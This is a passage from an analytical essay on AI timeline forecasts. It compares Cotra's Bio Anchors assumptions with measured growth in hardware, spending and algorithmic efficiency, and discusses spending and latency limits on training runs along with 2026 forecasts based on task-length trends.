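Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the report with data from Epoch AI. The table adds growth rates from the earlier sections on hardware:

| Assumption | Cotra's yearly rate | Measured yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.32 | 1.49 (2023–2025) |
| Spending on the largest run | About 1.4 after 2025, faster before | About 3.5 since 2020 |
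| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.26 to 1.41 | About 3 |

Alexander considers Cotra's figures for prices and spending impressively close, since she expected budgets to grow rapidly up to 2025. That judgement is fair for those years, but she also forecast that growth would slow sharply from 2025, and there is no sign of that yet.

The report's biggest error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one OpenAI study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving every 16 months, or progress of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed even slower progress in her forecast because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on general abilities. Alexander explains that the study instead understated progress, because AlexNet's task was already easy by then and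 algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

He reports that the assumptions together implied growth in "effective compute" (computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) of 3.6-fold a year. The actual figure was about 10.7-fold. Effective compute must grow by a factor of 10^11 to get from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon median. That takes 20 years at 3.6-fold a year, which leads to 2040, and less than 11 years at 10.7-fold, which leads to 2031.

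A fuller recalculation gives a similar date. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which gave a median in the early 2040s. Alexander writes that John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into this version in 2025 and got 2030. The growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's estimate, little more than an informed guess, that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

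Cotra's odd collection of anchors did surprisingly little harm to the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Alexander finds that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. He also argues that the shortest horizon has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience each training example requires, with the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token now complete tasks lasting hours, which makes short-horizon training look more promising. Karnofsky described the mechanism in 2021, when he pointed out that a model can write an essay by repeatedly writing a good next sentence.

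Yudkowsky's prediction has a mixed record too. No new paradigm had replaced large neural networks by 2026, and progress stayed fairly smooth, but he was right that a date around 2050 was probably too late. He also named the mixture-of-experts design, which many leading models now use, as the kind of improvement that could upset the calculation, although he didn't expect that one to succeed.

All of this tests the forecast's inputs. Nobody has built transformative AI as Cotra defined it, so it is too early to say whether 2030 or 2050 is more accurate.

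### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Training compute used to grow more slowly. The 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, the source of the doubling times given earlier, covers 123 notable AI systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Researchers had roughly constant budgets and used whatever the hardware of the day could do. After neural networks began to win contests in the early 2010s, the doubling time dropped to about six months. Around the end of 2015, companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest.

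Epoch AI puts the current growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, spending has to supply the rest:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 25% of the growth (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5) and spending for the other 75%. Part of that spending goes on running chips for longer rather than buying more of them.

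Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Suppose the largest training run of 2026 costs $1 billion:

| Year | Cost at 3.4-fold growth a year |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion |
| 2028 | $12 billion |
| 2030 | $134 billion |
| 2031 | $450 billion |
| 2033 | $5 trillion |
| 2035 | $61 trillion |

The cost would pass Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP in 2031 and reach about twice GDP in 2035. A company can delay reaching the limit by giving its largest run a bigger share of its computing power, but if that share is 10% now, it can grow at most tenfold. Investors would also have to see returns at each stage, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

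Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3% a year, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 19 months, almost exactly as it did before 2010. A thousandfold increase would take 16 years, compared with a little over four at the present rate. Nearly all of the growth would come from better chips, so the limits on improving them would matter far more than they do now.

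### Waiting between training steps

A training run must also finish in a reasonable time, but part of the work must be done in sequence. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every weight should change, combine their results and update the model, and the next step can't begin until the new weights are ready. Within a step, the computation passes through the model's layers one after another and then back again. When several chips share a layer, they must exchange partial results before the next layer can start. Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic but doesn't remove these delays, as Amdahl's law predicts.

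Developers can keep more chips busy by processing more text in each training step, which reduces the number of steps. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) found that beyond a "critical batch size", the extra examples add little new information about how to change the weights. At that size, training takes twice the minimum amount of data and twice the minimum number of steps, so a larger batch could at most halve the number of steps.

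A hypothetical run shows how this limits its size. The model has 200 layers, and each pass through a layer, forwards or backwards, involves at least 100 microseconds of delay. A step then takes at least 0.04 seconds, and three months allow about 200 million steps. With 30 million tokens per step, the model can read 6 × 10^15 tokens. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for that much data is 3 × 10^14 parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

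6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15) ≈ 10^31 FLOP

No amount of money would make a larger run of this design finish in three months. Because the best model size grows with the data, the limit follows a square:

largest run ∝ (tokens per step × length of run ÷ delay per step)²

Halving the delay would therefore allow a run four times as large. Faster clocks would shorten the fixed delays in chips and network switches, but adding more units per chip would not.

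*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) modelled these delays for three-month training runs. It found that chips would begin to spend much of their time waiting in runs above about 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP would be impossible even if most of the hardware sat idle. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that other obstacles would limit training compute first. It estimated that in 2030 electricity would limit runs to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, while delays would limit them to about 3 × 10^31. It later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027 and 10^31 in late 2031.

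Developers have several ways to raise the limit. The critical batch size tends to increase as a model improves, so later runs may be able to use much bigger batches. Wider models with fewer layers need fewer exchanges per step. Companies can also let groups of chips train separate copies and average them only every few hundred steps. That reduces traffic between distant sites, but each copy still has to work through its layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that bigger batches or shallower models, if they worked well, could allow much larger runs, so 10^31 is a limit only for current designs.

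Cotra's three factors don't include the limit that delays place on the size of a training run. In the worked example for 2045, the developer carries out about 4 × 10^31 actual operations, and better algorithms make up the rest. This run is about four times the largest that could finish in three months under the delays assumed here. Because the limit grows with the square of the time, the run would take about six months.

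When a model trains by trial and error on long tasks, updates can be delayed by the time each attempt takes. If an attempt takes 15 minutes to write out, and every update waits for the attempts to finish, a three-month run has time for fewer than 9,000 updates. Thousands of chips can make attempts in parallel, and developers can start new attempts before the old ones are complete, although the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. As tasks get longer, though, the speed of generating a single stream of text becomes more important.

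### Forecasts in 2026

Alexander describes the current debate over when human-level AI will arrive as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That range leaves out many experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among its experts, assuming that such AI arrives this century. Its definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

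Many forecasters who expect advanced AI soon now base their forecasts on what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By May 2026 the best result was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that length. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses these measurements to estimate how much effective compute a system would need to replace human programmers at a leading AI company.

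Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a simple version of the method. If the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every 170 days, it will reach one month about four years later, in 2029. By then, automation might be speeding up AI research substantially. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time of this 80% measure at 4.2 months. At that pace, the same increase would take three years.

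These extrapolations depend indirectly on chips, because the trend comes from years in which training compute grew about fivefold annually. Suppose that task length rises with a fixed power of effective compute, and that algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time for task length would rise from 4.2 months to between seven and eight months. Redwood Research expects the growth in computing to start slowing at about the time its forecast reaches month-long tasks. A delay of a year or two in the trend could therefore matter a great deal, because computing growth might then slow before AI can do much of the research itself.

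Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives this possibility more weight. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his argument is that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models, used to take up a small share of training computation, so companies could increase it enormously without spending much more in total. They can no longer do this once it uses as much computation as the rest of training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord also estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long. Longer thinking requires more computation every time someone uses the model. His estimate rests on a few charts published by AI companies, and better training methods could change the ratio.

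Progress in algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running language models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of that. To isolate the algorithms, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where prices should stay close to costs, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which would take almost three years to achieve from chips alone at their 1.49-fold annual gain.

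These figures are for using models, however, and better algorithms for training may depend on growth in hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed, and these improvements accounted for less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. For small models, algorithms had improved far more slowly. If that pattern continues, the threefold yearly gain is partly a result of the growth in training compute and would shrink when that growth slows.
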